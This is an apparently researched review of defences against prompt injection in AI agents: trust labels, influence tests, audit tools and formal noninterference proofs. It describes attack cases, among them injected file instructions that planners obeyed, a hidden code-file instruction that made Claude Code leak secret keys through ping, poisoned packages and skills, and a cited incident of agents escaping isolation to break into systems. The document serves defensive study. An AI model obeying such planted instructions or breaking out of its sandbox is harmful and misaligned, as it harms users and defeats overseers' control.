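- **Agent conversations:** 40 chats in which an agent searched the web, email or a calendar. In 20 of them the answer didn't need the untrusted result.

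| Test | Exactly right label (7B / 70B) | Possible improvements found (7B / 70B) | Improved labels that left out a needed source (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records | 85.9% / 85.9% | not reported | not reported |
| News, perfect retrieval | 74.7% / 73.5% | 56.7% / 39.3% | 22.7% / 18.6% |
| News, realistic search | 63.8% / 64.5% | 49.8% / 39.9% | 30.3% / 26.1% |
| Agent conversations | not reported | 85% / 95% | 5.6% / 9.5% |

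The 86% figure includes an extra step that discards labels with a small average contribution. Without that step, the figure was 81%. Only 647 of the 3,465 news questions allowed a better label, so a system that always kept the most restrictive label would have been exactly right on the other 2,818, or 81%. The method was exactly right less often than that, but it helped on about 367 questions, where the smaller model correctly removed an unnecessary label from the answer.

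For the first two datasets, the researchers also used the reference answer as the note to score, instead of one the model had written. In the agent conversations, the models scored their own answers. Every error disappeared when the researchers substituted the reference answers, so the errors came from poor answers to the original question.

Regeneration did little harm when the answer didn't need the untrusted source. ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.005 for the smaller model and 0.025 for the larger one. When the answer did need the untrusted source, the score fell by 0.34 for the smaller model and 0.31 for the larger one.

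Results depended heavily on λ, and the best value was higher for news than for the personal records. A firm would have to choose λ without knowing the correct labels. As Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can also add distracting material that stops the system from finding a better label, so that notes stay untrusted unnecessarily.

### What the rerun still lets through

Siddiqui and colleagues describe the safety of the returned text as a guarantee that holds even against adversarial documents. That is right for the words of the regenerated note, if the input labels are correct. But the application decides whether to return that note by scoring the original note on the full context, and the website may have influenced both. The label L′ and the choice between y and y′ therefore depend on untrusted text, while y′ is labelled as if no untrusted text had influenced its selection.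 This is an inference from the procedure, not a result in the paper, but it fits Denning's definition of an implicit flow.

With two labels, the flow is at most one bit per note. Suppose the firm's contract gives the due date for Acme's invoices, and the agent pays on time without asking whenever its note of that date is trusted. An attacker who adds or removes distracting text on the website could influence whether the agent pays or stops to ask the user, but couldn't change the date or the account. Over many notes the bits add up, as they do with repeated yes/no answers.

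Finer labels widen the channel because they may let an attacker influence which documents the model sees in the rerun. Suppose each supplier record has its own label, and a newer record corrects the address in an older one. If the attacker can steer the search towards a label that excludes the newer record, the regenerated note will contain the outdated address, even though the label permits every source used to write it.

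The same paper describes one way to close this channel. If a note's required label is known in advance, the application can skip the search and give the model only the documents that label allows. For example, an address for posting contracts has to be trusted, so the application could always have the agent write that note from trusted sources alone, and nothing on the website would affect the choice. The influence test is more useful when nobody yet knows what a note is for.

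### Screening the context before each step

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, put the test before the model writes anything. Their system, whose name stands for Robust Tool-Based Agent System, divides the history into labelled regions and repeats these steps:

1. A screener reads the full history and marks the regions that the next step depends on.
2. The application joins the labels of the marked regions.
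3. It removes every region whose label doesn't fit under that join.
4. The agent's model reads what is left and requests a tool call.
5. If the join breaks the tool's policy, the application asks the user.
6. The tool's result takes the join of its own label and the label from step 2.

If the user asks for a note of Acme's registered office, the screener should mark only the request and the register entry. The join of their labels is T, so the application removes the website and the agent writes a trusted note. If the screener also marks the website, the join is U, so the website stays visible and the note is untrusted. As in Siddiqui and colleagues' rerun, a mistake by the screener can't put the website's words into a trusted note.

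The researchers built two screeners. One asks a language model to list the relevant regions. The other has the agent draft its next message, then estimates how much each region contributed to the draft from a small open model's attention scores, which measure the weight that the model puts on each earlier piece of text. A small neural network turns the scores into a decision. In tests, attention scores from small open models also helped to predict what GPT-4o and Claude depended on, although the scores for regions that mattered overlapped heavily with the scores for regions that didn't. For Claude, 44% of the scores for regions that mattered were below 0.2, as were most of the scores for regions that didn't.

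On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the system stopped every attack that broke its policies. It failed to track one workspace case because the injection was in text labelled as the user's own. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell by 10% with the model as screener and by 7.4% with the attention screener. The researchers trained the attention screener on 40 cases from AgentDojo itself, so its result may overstate how well it works elsewhere.

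Zhong and colleagues also tested the screeners more directly, using 37 invented shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks that involved private data. They measured how often the system attached exactly the right categories of private data to a tool call. The language model did so 70% of the time and the attention screener 57.3%. With no screener, assuming that every call used all the private data in the context was right 56.7% of the time, so the attention screener barely helped.

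Both screeners read the untrusted text, which exposes them to manipulation. Zhong and colleagues argue that, because of the redaction, a screener's mistakes can cause unnecessary questions or missing information but can't compromise security. This argument has the same gap as the rerun, since an attacker's page can affect which label the screener chooses. For an agent with two labels, the attacker can again influence whether the application removes the page and whether the user gets a question.

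On the banking tasks, using the language model as screener raised the average price per task from 1.5 cents for an undefended agent to 3.2 cents, and the time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds. Zhong and colleagues say that when labels have no strict ranking, the label search would need 16 to 64 extra calls for a typical lattice with four to six levels. With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, Siddiqui and colleagues' search needs one scoring run and, if the label passes, one rerun.

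### Auditing the log afterwards

An application can also check for influence from untrusted text after the agent has finished. *Ghost in the Agent* introduces NeuroTaint, which reads a complete log of tool calls, memory operations and the model's reasoning, and reports which untrusted sources affected which sinks. Because it runs afterwards, it can't block a payment, but it could help the firm find the payments that a hacked website influenced.

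NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph with a node for each tool call. When the agent saves a note, the tool stores the source labels with it, and it restores them when a later session reads the note. At each sink, it takes every source that the graph connects to the call and compares the source's text with the call's arguments. There are four checks, from the strictest to the loosest:

1. A unique marker that NeuroTaint planted in the source appears in the arguments.
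2. The two texts share enough wording, measured against the length of the shorter one.
3. The two texts are close in meaning, according to numerical representations of their sentences.
4. A chunk of the source is close in meaning to the arguments, even if the whole document isn't.

If all four fail, NeuroTaint uses a counterfactual test. It replaces the source with a neutral message such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. With the published prompt, the model only predicts what the agent would do.

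NeuroTaint neutralises one source at a time. It has a rule for two sources that were both necessary, and reports both. But if the website and the trade directory were each enough to persuade the agent to switch payment tools, the judge could correctly answer that removing either one would change nothing, and NeuroTaint would report neither. The semantic checks would catch the account number, but not an influence that doesn't appear in the arguments.

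The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, the untrusted source was meant to affect the sink. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and took the majority verdict.

| Detector | Precision: share of alarms that were right | Recall: share of real flows found | F1: harmonic mean of the two |
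|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

The baseline is a poor measure of FIDES. A detector that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, higher than the baseline's. If every source were labelled and the labels survived in storage, FIDES itself would treat any call after an untrusted source as tainted and should miss very few flows. The baseline flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. On two existing benchmarks that label unsafe actions, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, the two detectors scored almost the same.

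NeuroTaint found 28 of the 30 flows that crossed sessions or agents, while the baseline found 5. But NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 control scenarios in which the agent's output covered the same subject as an untrusted source without depending on it. If the website also gives the address in the Mill Lane note, a checker that compares meaning is likely to attribute the note to the website, even though the agent used the register.

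A second model can remove some of these alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false ones but also 8 of the 187 real ones. The reviewer judged whether each action was unsafe, not whether the source had influenced it.

Auditing takes about a quarter of a second per run and doesn't slow the agent down. The counterfactual judge reads the original log, including the attacker's text. The paper tests attacks on the agent but not on the auditor, so its results don't show how the judge would respond to a page written to mislead it.

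### How much text makes no difference

These tests are worthwhile only if models often ignore part of what they read. In *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in software that inserts values into a prompt and then uses the model's answer, for example as a database query. They took 4,154 Python files from public projects and had GPT-5.2 fill in plausible values and answer the prompts. They then classified 9,083 input-output pairs by how the input affected the output, using 24 categories that range from word-for-word copying, through summaries and yes/no decisions, to no visible effect.

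In 15.4% of the input-output pairs, the input's content left no trace in the output. A rule that taints every output with all its inputs would be too strict for these pairs but right about most of the rest. The figure may not apply to an agent that has read dozens of pages, because its context probably contains a larger share of irrelevant text than a short prompt that a programmer wrote for one purpose.

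Xu and colleagues then used the categories to find security flaws. They had 353 pairs of an input and a dangerous operation, and reviewers judged that an attacker could reach the operation in 110 of them. A filter that ruled out every input whose categories all indicated no effect removed 41 pairs, two of them wrongly. Claude Opus 4.6 checked the rest by reading the code, and the two steps together reached an F1 of 0.923. The filter alone reached 0.512, so most of the improvement came from the second step.

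The two errors show that looking at the output isn't enough. In cases such as a system prompt that subtly shaped the style of the generated code, the classifier detected no effect even though the input had influenced the result. The method also classifies each input using a harmless sample value, but a model might ignore an ordinary value and still follow an attacker's instruction in the same position.

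### What a wrong answer costs

| Method | Cost of wrongly finding no influence | Cost of wrongly finding influence | Who can manipulate it | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label search with a rerun | The new note lacks a fact or contains a made-up one | The note stays untrusted | Anyone whose text is in the context, but only over which label and version the application keeps | One scoring run per label tried, plus the rerun |
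| RTBAS | The agent lacks information it needs | The untrusted text stays visible and the user may get a question | Anyone whose text is in the history, again only over the choice of label | One screening call, or a draft message, per step |
| NeuroTaint | The audit misses a real flow | An analyst investigates a false alarm | Possibly anyone whose text is in the log, through the judge | None while the agent works; afterwards up to one per source, for sinks where matching finds nothing |
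| Categories for prompt inputs | A security flaw goes unreported | A programmer checks harmless code | An attacker who supplies a value unlike the sample | Calls to create and classify a sample, then one to check the code |

The first two methods can set labels for a payment check because the application removes the untrusted text before the model writes the final version. NeuroTaint and the prompt categories only estimate whether untrusted text influenced a note. If an application used either to mark existing notes as trusted, one missed influence would be enough to let an attacker's words through. Both are better suited to ranking notes for review or tracing the damage after a break-in.

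A rerun can't make account number 4417 trusted, because it came only from Acme's website. But if the agent saves the address and the account number as separate notes, the application can regenerate the address from the register alone and store it as trusted, while the account number keeps the label U.

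## What do the formal guarantees leave out?

When the application regenerates the Mill Lane note without Acme's website in the context, the join rule gives the new note the label T. The assurance this label provides depends on what has been proved about the system that assigned it. Existing proofs cover different kinds of influence and rest on assumptions about models, tools and labels that a real firm may not meet.

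### Noninterference

The strictest property in general use is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. For integrity, it means that changing the untrusted inputs never changes a trusted output. Write x =_T x′ if two sets of inputs agree on everything labelled T, and let p(x) be everything the program produces from x. The program satisfies noninterference if

x =_T x′ implies p(x) =_T p(x′)

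If the purchasing agent runs twice with the same request and the same register entry but different versions of Acme's website, every note labelled T must be the same in both runs.

A program can break this rule by copying:

```
note := page
```

It can also break it by branching:

```
note := "hold"
if page contains "shipped" then note := "pay"
```

The copying program has an explicit flow because the page's text ends up in the note. The branching program has an implicit flow because whoever edits the page chooses which of the programmer's two prewritten notes the firm gets, even though no text from the page is copied into either.

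Agents have both explicit and implicit flows. If the user says "note what Acme's website says about payments", the page supplies the note's text. If the user says "when Acme's website lists our order as shipped, save the note 'Pay Acme's invoice'", the user has dictated every word, and the page determines only whether the note is saved.

A system that tracked only copied text would label the dictated note T. FIDES would label it U, because the planner's decision to save the note depends on the page, and the label on that decision passes to whatever the tool writes. But if the page doesn't list the order, the agent saves nothing, and FIDES has nothing to label. Suppose the user also told the agent to cancel any order that has no such note by Friday. On Friday, the agent reads that instruction in a new session, finds no note and nothing untrusted in the store, and cancels the order in a trusted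 context. Someone could therefore cause the cancellation by removing the order from the website.

### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues claim only explicit secrecy for their loop, a weaker property than full noninterference. They take the property from earlier work on taint tracking and define it for confidentiality.

At any moment, the agent has a planner state σ, a latest message m and a datastore d, which holds everything the tools can read or write. The agent's tool calls change the datastore. Let g be the combined effect of the calls in one run, so that applying g to another datastore repeats the same calls there. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if two datastores agree on every public item. (L stands for low confidentiality.) The pair (σ, m) satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every d₁,

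whenever (σ, m, d₁) →* (σ′, m′, d₁′) with effect g, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ =_L d₂

The definition requires that replaying the calls from one run on a datastore with different secrets produce the same public data. It doesn't require that the agent would have made the same calls with different secrets, so it permits implicit flows. For example, if the agent searches the web for redundancy rules only when the payroll file lists a redundancy, someone who can see the searches learns about the redundancy, although no text from the file left the firm.

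Read literally, the definition is even weaker, because the replay also keeps the arguments of each call. If the agent reads a salary in one call and puts it in a public message in the next, the replay posts the same message whatever the other payroll file contains. The formal condition holds even though the agent has leaked a salary. FIDES would still block the message because its argument has a secret label, so the label checks protect more than the formal property requires.

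Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because they thought noninterference would in effect forbid any call that may write public data after any call that may have read secret data. Once the agent had opened the payroll file, it couldn't search the web or post to an open channel for the rest of the session, because the payroll figures might have affected which calls it made. The equivalent rule for integrity would stop an agent that had opened one web page from updating any trusted record.

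They also argue that explicit secrecy, combined with rules on which tool calls may follow which, stops most practical prompt injections. An attacker who sees the sequence of calls could learn only a limited amount. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracked private data on Android phones, made the same compromise.

### When data becomes control

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, object that a property that ignores control flow is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because leaks through control can then be made efficient. A few fixed branches leak little, but a loop can leak everything:

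```
note := ""
for i from 1 to 34
    if bit i of page = 1 then add "1" to note
    else add "0" to note
```

Nothing in this program copies the page, but the page's author can still make the note contain any 34-bit number, such as a ten-digit account number.

An ordinary programmer would have to write that loop on purpose, but an agent can produce something similar by accident, because its model writes code and chooses its next step from what it has read. Garby and colleagues saw this when they ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies switched off. One task asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In two runs, the planner wrote a program that read the file and followed its instructions, using a branch for each tool. The planner had fixed the program before seeing any untrusted data, as CaMeL requires, but the file's contents determined which tools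 the program called, and the attack succeeded in both runs.

Garby and colleagues criticize FIDES' confidentiality guarantee. FIDES' strict integrity policy is harder to evade this way, because a planner that has read an untrusted page can't take any consequential action, whatever path it followed. That policy still doesn't cover calls the agent leaves out, such as the note about the shipped order.

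### A label on the control context

LLMbda's remedy is a label for the program's current position, usually called the program-counter label. It starts at the bottom of the lattice. When the program branches on an untrusted value, the branch runs with the label U, and everything it computes gets at least that label. Any code in the model's reply runs with the label of the conversation that produced it, so code that the model wrote after reading a web page can't produce a trusted result.

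Raising labels inside the branch doesn't cover the case where the program skips it. In the program that writes "hold" or "pay", the note "pay" would get the label U. But if the page doesn't mention shipping, the program skips the branch and the note "hold" keeps the label T, so the attacker would still control whether a trusted "hold" exists.

LLMbda stops the run if a branch with a restricted label tries to add to a conversation with a less restricted one. The conversation with the model is the only state a program can change. In the paper's example, a program tells the model that x is false. If a secret is true, it then tells the model that x is true, and finally it asks for x. When the secret is true, the interpreter halts at the second message. Relabelling the conversation as secret instead of halting would be harmless in that case, but when the secret is false, the conversation would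 stay public and reveal the secret.

A developer can avoid the halt by assigning the restricted label before the branch. For the shipped order, the application could create an entry reading "Acme's order: status unknown" with the label U before the agent opens the website. Friday's session would then read an untrusted entry whatever the page contained, and a strict policy would block the cancellation.

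Branching on an untrusted value raises the program-counter label, but passing the value along does not, so a plan can move a hidden page from one tool to another and still update trusted records afterwards. The argument that noninterference would forbid almost every later write therefore holds for a planner that reads the data itself, but much less for one that keeps the data in variables.

#### The theorem

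Because models sample their words at random, Garby and colleagues state their theorem in terms of probabilities. Let μ be the distribution of results that an observer can see. Its probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the run never finishes. Two such distributions μ and ν are compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if some third distribution ω assigns each result a probability at least as high as μ and ν do, and its probabilities add up to at most 1.

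Let C be the starting conversation and e the program, and let ∼_m mean that two things look the same to an observer at level m. The theorem is that for every level m,

if C₀ ∼_m C₁ and e₀ ∼_m e₁, then μ₀ ⌣ μ₁

With m = T, an attacker who changes only untrusted inputs can't change the trusted results, except by affecting whether the run finishes. Suppose that with the genuine website, the agent's trusted result is "pay" with probability 0.6 and "hold" with probability 0.3, and 10% of runs don't finish. The table shows two possible outcomes with a tampered website:

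| Tampered website | "pay" | "hold" | Unfinished | Smallest total for ω | Allowed by the theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | Yes |
| Case B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | No |

In case A, the attacker may have stopped some runs but hasn't turned any "pay" into "hold". In case B, unfinished runs alone can't explain the change.

If every run finishes, the two distributions must be identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at most the average of the two chances of not finishing, here (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. Runs that a policy check halts count as unfinished, because the definitions assign them no result. A system that blocks often therefore has a looser bound, and an attacker who can trigger blocks at will can still stop the system from finishing its work.

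Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

#### What it costs

The most obvious drawback is that the interpreter halts some harmless runs. The rule also makes retries difficult, because a failed attempt that has read real data taints every later attempt. Randori avoids this with practice runs on artificial data, but violations of the label rules don't arise during practice, so a plan can pass there and halt on the real data.

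Full noninterference also makes some tasks impossible. In three of the 16 banking tasks, the agent has to act on the contents of an untrusted file, which it can do only if those contents are endorsed. In runs on GPT-5.2 without attacks, Randori with endorsement completed 36 of 48, and CaMeL without policy checks completed 32, a difference well within the margins of error. Endorsement suspends the integrity guarantee for the endorsed values, so this result doesn't show how many tasks an agent could complete under full noninterference.

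The attack results are also weaker evidence for the labels than they seem. In 97 of the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks, the attack needs a tool call or a file that the agent's plan would never include. Fixing the plan in advance stops nearly all of these attacks without any labels. Stopping the attacks in the other 47 pairs depends more on the labels, but even there CaMeL with its policies switched off resisted 138 of 141 attacks on one model.

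### Assumptions that fail in practice

Costa and colleagues assume a deterministic model, which always gives the same reply to the same input. Deployed agents usually sample their replies, so this assumption fails in ordinary use. Garby and colleagues first made the same assumption and listed it as a limitation, but a later version of their paper uses probabilities instead. They still assume that each reply depends only on the conversation so far, which wouldn't hold for a service that keeps its own memory between calls.

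Sampling has little effect on the labels, because a random reply still comes from the same sources and gets the join of their labels. Sampling matters more for implicit flows, because a web page may change only the probability that the agent saves a note.

Wrong **input labels** do more harm, because the proofs guarantee only that labels spread correctly from their starting values. Costa and colleagues treat user messages, system messages and tool descriptions as trusted. But agents now often get tool descriptions from other companies' servers, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the source of an instruction given to an agent is hard to assess. An application that loads old notes into the system message also breaks the assumption that these inputs can be trusted.

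Labels can also miss information in the shape of the data. FIDES hides the untrusted fields of each email from its planner, but the planner can still see how many emails there are if the list itself has the label T. If the user has told the agent to pause the sale when more than ten customers have complained, an attacker can change the count by sending a few empty emails. The list would need the label U to prevent this.

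The guarantees also depend on the **software that tracks the labels** working correctly. Garby and colleagues found that when a plan inserts an untrusted value into a template, CaMeL's interpreter treats the resulting text as trusted. A plan that filled in "Acme now takes payments at account ___" from the website would therefore produce a supplier note labeled trusted, even though this is an explicit flow. Zhou and colleagues' proof that their types constrain the whole agent holds only if developers write the retry logic and all the surrounding code in the same typed language. Garby and colleagues proved that their own interpreter follows its rules, but the proof doesn't cover outside tools. The banking tools in their tests were functions written in LLMbda itself.

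The proofs assume that the agent can't reach the code that enforces the rules, but the model may also attack this software directly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

Trusted tools are another weak point because the FIDES model assumes that the application knows everything each tool may read and write. That is plausible for a calendar but not for a command line, which can access almost any file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which required human approval for many commands that could send data out but allowed ping, a network-testing command, without it. An instruction hidden in a code file told the agent to read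 secret keys and pass them to ping. Ping then made a DNS query to find the server, and the query carried the keys to the attacker. Labeling the keys correctly wouldn't have prevented this unless the policy counted ping as a way of sending data.

Costa and colleagues leave **timing and message length** out of their model and don't measure how much information these channels leak. Someone watching an encrypted connection can see how much data the agent sends and when. Timing can also affect integrity. A website that slows an agent down could make it miss a payment deadline, and a later session would then act on a clock reading that it trusts. LLMbda's theorem covers only final results, so it doesn't address timing either.

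### Three meanings of "trusted"

A firm that sees "T" next to a note could take the label to mean that the note contains no copied untrusted text, that no untrusted text influenced the note, or that the note is true. The table assumes that the input labels are correct.

| System | No untrusted text copied in | No untrusted influence | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking of copies only | Yes | No | No |
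| FIDES | Yes | Covers what the planner read before saving the note, but not the effects of calls it left out | No |
| LLMbda without endorsement | Yes | Yes, except on whether the run finishes | No |
| LLMbda with endorsement | Not for endorsed values | Not for endorsed values | No |

A regenerated note falls between FIDES and LLMbda, because untrusted text can still affect which version the application keeps. TMA-NM doesn't fit the table, because Louck's theorems limit which actions a stored item may authorise. Of these systems, TMA-NM comes closest to checking truth, because it requires two independent confirmations.

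The two attacks that succeeded against Randori show that controlling which sources influence an agent doesn't ensure that their contents are true. Both were runs of the same case, in which the user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with their own payment request. The agent did what the user asked, and the plan had endorsed the file in advance. Without endorsement, the label check would block this payment, but it would also block every legitimate payment that depends on a file.

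Garby and colleagues count four systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, whose remaining failures are of this type: a payment dictated by a document or an answer that quotes a planted hotel review. They conclude that these cases reflect a limit of information-flow control in general rather than a flaw in any one design.

### Measuring influence in bits

A system can limit how much influence untrusted data has through control flow, instead of ignoring that influence or forbidding it. Quantitative information flow measures the influence in bits. If untrusted data can make the agent follow any of N different paths, the choice of path carries at most log₂ N bits, the same limit as for a typed answer with N possible values.

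| How the agent chooses its actions | Possible paths | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan without branches | 1 | 0 bits |
| Fixed plan with three yes/no conditions | 2³ = 8 | 3 bits |
| Planner picks each of five calls from 11 tools | 11⁵ = 161,051 | about 17.3 bits |

These figures count only the order of the calls, and free-text arguments would add far more. AgentDojo's banking tasks have eleven tools, so even a short session gives an attacker many call sequences to choose from if the planner reads untrusted text before each step. Writing the plan first reduces the limit to a few bits, unless the plan repeats questions in a loop.

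Garby and colleagues show how to enforce this kind of limit on endorsed values in LLMbda without changing the theorems. For the note about Acme's shipment, the limit would be one bit per check, because the page can only affect whether the agent saves the note. To keep a running total, the store would have to record every check, even when the agent saved nothing.

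## What label should a skill written from untrusted documentation carry?

The supplier note stores a fact. Agents also store skills, which are procedures in text or code that they later load and follow or run. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a memory, which records what happened, from a skill, which specifies how to act. A skill that an agent writes after reading an untrusted page should be labeled U for the same reason a note should, but that label rules out most of the uses people want skills for.

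### How agents write skills

Many skills are instruction files. In October 2025 Anthropic released an open format for them, in which a skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file with a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Skills in the Wild* that an agent loads the short description first, reads the full instructions if the task matches, and runs the scripts only when it needs them.

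Some coding agents keep a library of small programs they have written. According to *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), such an agent retrieves the most similar programs for each new task, then either runs one or writes a new one modelled on them. Other agents record the steps that completed a task and imitate them when a similar request arrives.

In each case, stored data comes to control what the agent does. A planner can keep the supplier note in a variable and pass the account number to a tool without reading the note, but it has to read an instruction file to follow it. It can run a script without reading it, but then anyone who influenced the script's text controls what happens next.

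A SKILL.md file may also change which actions need approval, because it can list tools that the agent may use without asking. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that in at least one major agent this list removes confirmation prompts but doesn't restrict the skill to the listed tools. If an agent writes the list after reading a web page, the page could help remove the user's approval prompts, so an application should ignore such lists in untrusted files.

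### A script from a tutorial

In an invented example, the firm also has a coding agent. The user asks it for a reusable script that publishes the firm's order page on a hosting service called Hostlane. The agent finds a third-party tutorial that recommends a package named hostlane-upload, and writes this:

```
install hostlane-upload
build the order page
run hostlane-upload with the firm's access key
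```

The script does what the user wanted. But the tutorial's author chose the package, and the package's publisher can now run code on the firm's computer with the firm's key. Under the conservative rule, which joins every label in the context and requires trusted arguments for consequential actions, the label has these effects:

1. **Writing.** The tutorial is in the context, so the whole script gets the label U, including the build line, which the agent could have written without the tutorial. The agent may save the script as an untrusted file. It may not save it among skills that later sessions trust by default, or overwrite a trusted script with it.
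2. **Storage.** An ordinary file has no place for a trust label, so the store must keep one beside it. The agent may not copy the script to a place that drops the label, such as a shared code repository. Any new skill that the agent models on this one is also untrusted.
3. **Loading.** If a later session reads the script, its context becomes untrusted and the agent can take no further consequential actions. Reading the skill's one-line description has the same effect. An application that loads every description at the start must hide those of untrusted skills, or every session will start untrusted.
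4. **Execution.** When the user says "publish the order page", the choice to run the script is trusted but its contents are not, so the policy blocks the call. If the user approves it, the script downloads a package that the agent has never read. The script's output, and every file it may have changed, then gets the label U.

The looser policy that Costa and colleagues applied to payments in their AgentDojo tests checks only the choice of tool, so a similar policy for scripts would let this script run. A single call to run a script can also contain many actions, and a check on the call alone does not examine each one. *Ghost in the Agent* treats the steps inside a skill as separate events when its log shows them, and otherwise lets a policy label the whole skill conservatively.

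Real coding agents often follow such pages. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model's commands, in twelve scenarios. Each scenario used a working Python project whose setup files or error messages led to a wrong package, an untrusted source or a version with known flaws. The agents were told to install the dependencies and check that the setup worked. They usually caught crude misspellings but installed from untrusted sources almost every time. In one comparison of two harnesses running the same model, the untrusted source was on the local machine, and the first harness caught the attack in 10 of 10 runs and the second in 9 of 30. When the source was an external website, the first caught it in 0 of 10 runs and the second in 10 of 10.

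### Four ways to handle the script

The firm could let the script inherit the tutorial's label and ask the user before each run. This is the simplest safe choice, but the user has to judge a whole program. Louck's monitor can ask trusted parties to confirm one value, such as a payee's account, but a script has no single value to confirm because any line might do harm.

It could also **run the script with only the permissions its label allows**, in a sandbox without the access key and without write access to trusted files. The package can then do little damage, but the script can't publish anything without the key. Many skills would have the same problem. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 public skills and found that half showed evidence that they could run shell commands, and 397 could both read credentials and reach the network. The limits also have to come from the label, because skill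 authors rarely state accurately what a skill needs. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable metadata listed any tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do.

Another option is to **split the script into a trusted skeleton and untrusted parameters**. A programmer writes the three steps and leaves a gap for the package name, which the agent fills in from the tutorial. Like an account number, a package name is short but can do a lot of harm, because it can bring in any amount of code. The gap should accept only packages on an approved list, each with an exact version and a hash of the file. The tutorial can then affect only which approved package the script uses.

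Finally, the agent could **rebuild the script from trusted sources**, such as the firm's own deployment guide, without the tutorial in its context. The join rule then gives the new script the label T, but its packages may still be untrustworthy because the model can choose them from memory. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a package under that name. Even without an attacker, coding agents tested in *YUL* (2026) declared outdated dependencies in 29% of runs with Claude Opus and 39% with DeepSeek.

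The firm can combine these options by letting the package prepare the files in a sandbox without the key, while a trusted tool uploads them. The files would still be labeled U, so someone would have to review them or accept untrusted content on the firm's website.

### What a test can endorse

Suppose the firm runs the script in a sandbox and the order page appears correctly on a test server. The run shows that this script produced the right page with that day's version of the package, but not that the package did nothing else or that the next version will behave the same way. Version changes matter for most skills that rely on other software. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' collection that declared a dependency, 2,830 had at least one without a fixed version.

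A sandboxed run also covers only the code that executes. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that changes the agent's lasting configuration. Nothing else in those skills mentions the script, so the sandbox runs never triggered it. Static analysis, which examines the files without running them, can find such a script, but it can miss a threat like the Hostlane script, whose three lines are harmless and whose danger is in a package outside the file. Pandey and colleagues' scanner checks that named packages exist, but an attacker's lookalike package would pass that check. Static analysis flagged 303 skills for malicious intent and the sandbox runs flagged 44, but only 11 skills were flagged by both.

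Bagmar and Saraf separate three requirements for a safe installation. The package must come from a trusted source, it must be the one the developer meant, and the requested version must have no known unpatched flaw. A passing test establishes none of these. Ordinary software can check them before any code runs, and in Bagmar and Saraf's experiments such a check closed most of the gap. Security advice in the prompt helped only with the problem it mentioned.

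Such a check can't detect a new flaw or the compromise of a trusted publisher. For example, attackers used a documentation change to publish cryptocurrency-mining versions of Ultralytics, a popular Python package, through the project's own build process.

Successful attempts are also weak grounds for admitting a skill to a library. *SkillsVote* (2026) describes a library that learns only from attempts judged successful and reusable, which is a sensible test of usefulness. But *SkillPoison* (2026) considers an attacker who can choose some of the successful examples and add comments to them, but can't alter any task, result or check. The attacker wants a skill that applies a behaviour where it isn't valid. In the Hostlane case, every example might come from a test site where skipping the backup was fine, and the agent might then write "skip the backup" as a general step.

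A test can justify a narrow endorsement if the record names the exact script, the exact version of every dependency, the checks that passed and the permitted use. Any change to these should cancel the endorsement. Some checks support a stronger endorsement because they hold for every run. For instance, the typed programs of Zhou and colleagues can't write a bibliography entry from an unapproved source.

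### What signatures and build records prove

Software developers can already record where programs come from with tools such as Sigstore, which ties a signature to an identity the publisher already has, such as a GitHub account, and records it in a public log. According to *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025), signatures let an AI agent check automatically that a component is intact, and make it harder for an attacker to pose as a known publisher. They don't stop an attacker from signing a package under a new name. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that the signature doesn't show which registry distributed the file.

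SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for another kind of record, which describes how a program was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record identifies the builder, the build instructions and parameters, and the hashes of the dependencies. This traces a finished program back to its source code, but the Hostlane script is itself source code, so the record doesn't trace it back to the tutorial. Lists of software components have a similar limit. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that they don't record which session made a change, which model and tools produced it, or whether a person reviewed it.

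If the firm's agent signs the script, the signature proves that the agent produced it and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the agent wrote it without untrusted influence. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) also warns against treating such records as proof that software is safe or that a human authorised it.

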